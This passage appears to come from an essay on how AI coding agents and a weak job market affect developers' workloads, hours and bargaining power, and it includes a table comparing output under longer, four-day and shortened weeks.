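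Earlier layoffs could still matter, though. A team that lost two people in 2024 may have postponed some of their work until 2026, and a company that cuts staff two years in a row is more short-staffed after the second cut. The share of respondents concerned about job security also rose, from 39% in 2024 to 46% in 2026. A developer worried about losing her job may work longer even if her own company has laid off nobody.

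A weak job market changes how developers respond to higher expectations, whatever caused them. With few vacancies elsewhere, a developer who dislikes a doubled target is more likely to stay and face the next one, which gives her more reason to limit her output. But competition for jobs also makes it dangerous to appear slow, as in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. This may be one reason so many developers display their AI use.

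AI and a weak job market can also combine to raise employers' expectations. A manager may believe that a developer with an AI agent can do twice as much, and feel able to demand it because the developer would struggle to find another job. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing similar teams that recruited in the same job market but adopted AI at different times. They would need the teams' actual targets and deadlines, as well as their output.

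### Keeping the saved time

Some developers are better able than others to keep the time that AI saves. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that AI's effects on working time depend on an engineer's position. The essay contrasts Simon Willison, who chooses his own hours and projects, with a junior engineer who described himself as "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he relayed his manager's instructions to it. Willison still found parallel work exhausting even though he could stop whenever he liked, so control over one's hours doesn't ensure rest.

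For employees, an agreement about shorter hours would have to limit the workload as well. If a company shortens the week but keeps raising the target, people may simply do the same work at a faster pace. Take the earlier example of a developer whose 20 weekly tasks each take 1.4 hours with AI instead of 2:

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Tasks | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hours, more tasks | 40 | 28.6 | +43% |
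| Four-day week | 32 | 22.9 | +14% |
| Same tasks, shorter week | 28 | 20 | 0% |

The four-day week gives the developer eight more free hours and the employer more work only if AI saves a lot of time. The Danish developers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey estimated that they saved only 5.6% of their time. At that rate, a developer on a four-day week would finish about 17 tasks, or 15% fewer than before. Agents may save much more, but an employer would need to know how much before it could promise shorter hours without losing output.

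An agreement that let developers keep part of any time they saved as time off could give them a reason to reveal the saving. They might then exaggerate it, so the employer would need to check that the same work still got done.

The reports on Amazon, Shopify and Mimecast describe no such agreement. Mimecast's bonuses may give employees part of the gain as money, but they don't shorten the working week or limit the workload. At Amazon, some engineers have taken their worries about AI to an employee group that campaigns on the company's carbon emissions. The group's organisers said they were in regular contact with several hundred employees, who increasingly talked about the stress of using AI at work.

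The New York Times reported that Amazon's programmers were not rushing to form a union. It compared their complaints with those of General Motors workers, who went on strike in 1936 partly because the company had sped up their work. A developer who refuses a higher target risks a poor review, particularly if her colleagues accept the target. Developers acting as a group could bargain over the target, including how much of any further time saved would go into more work.
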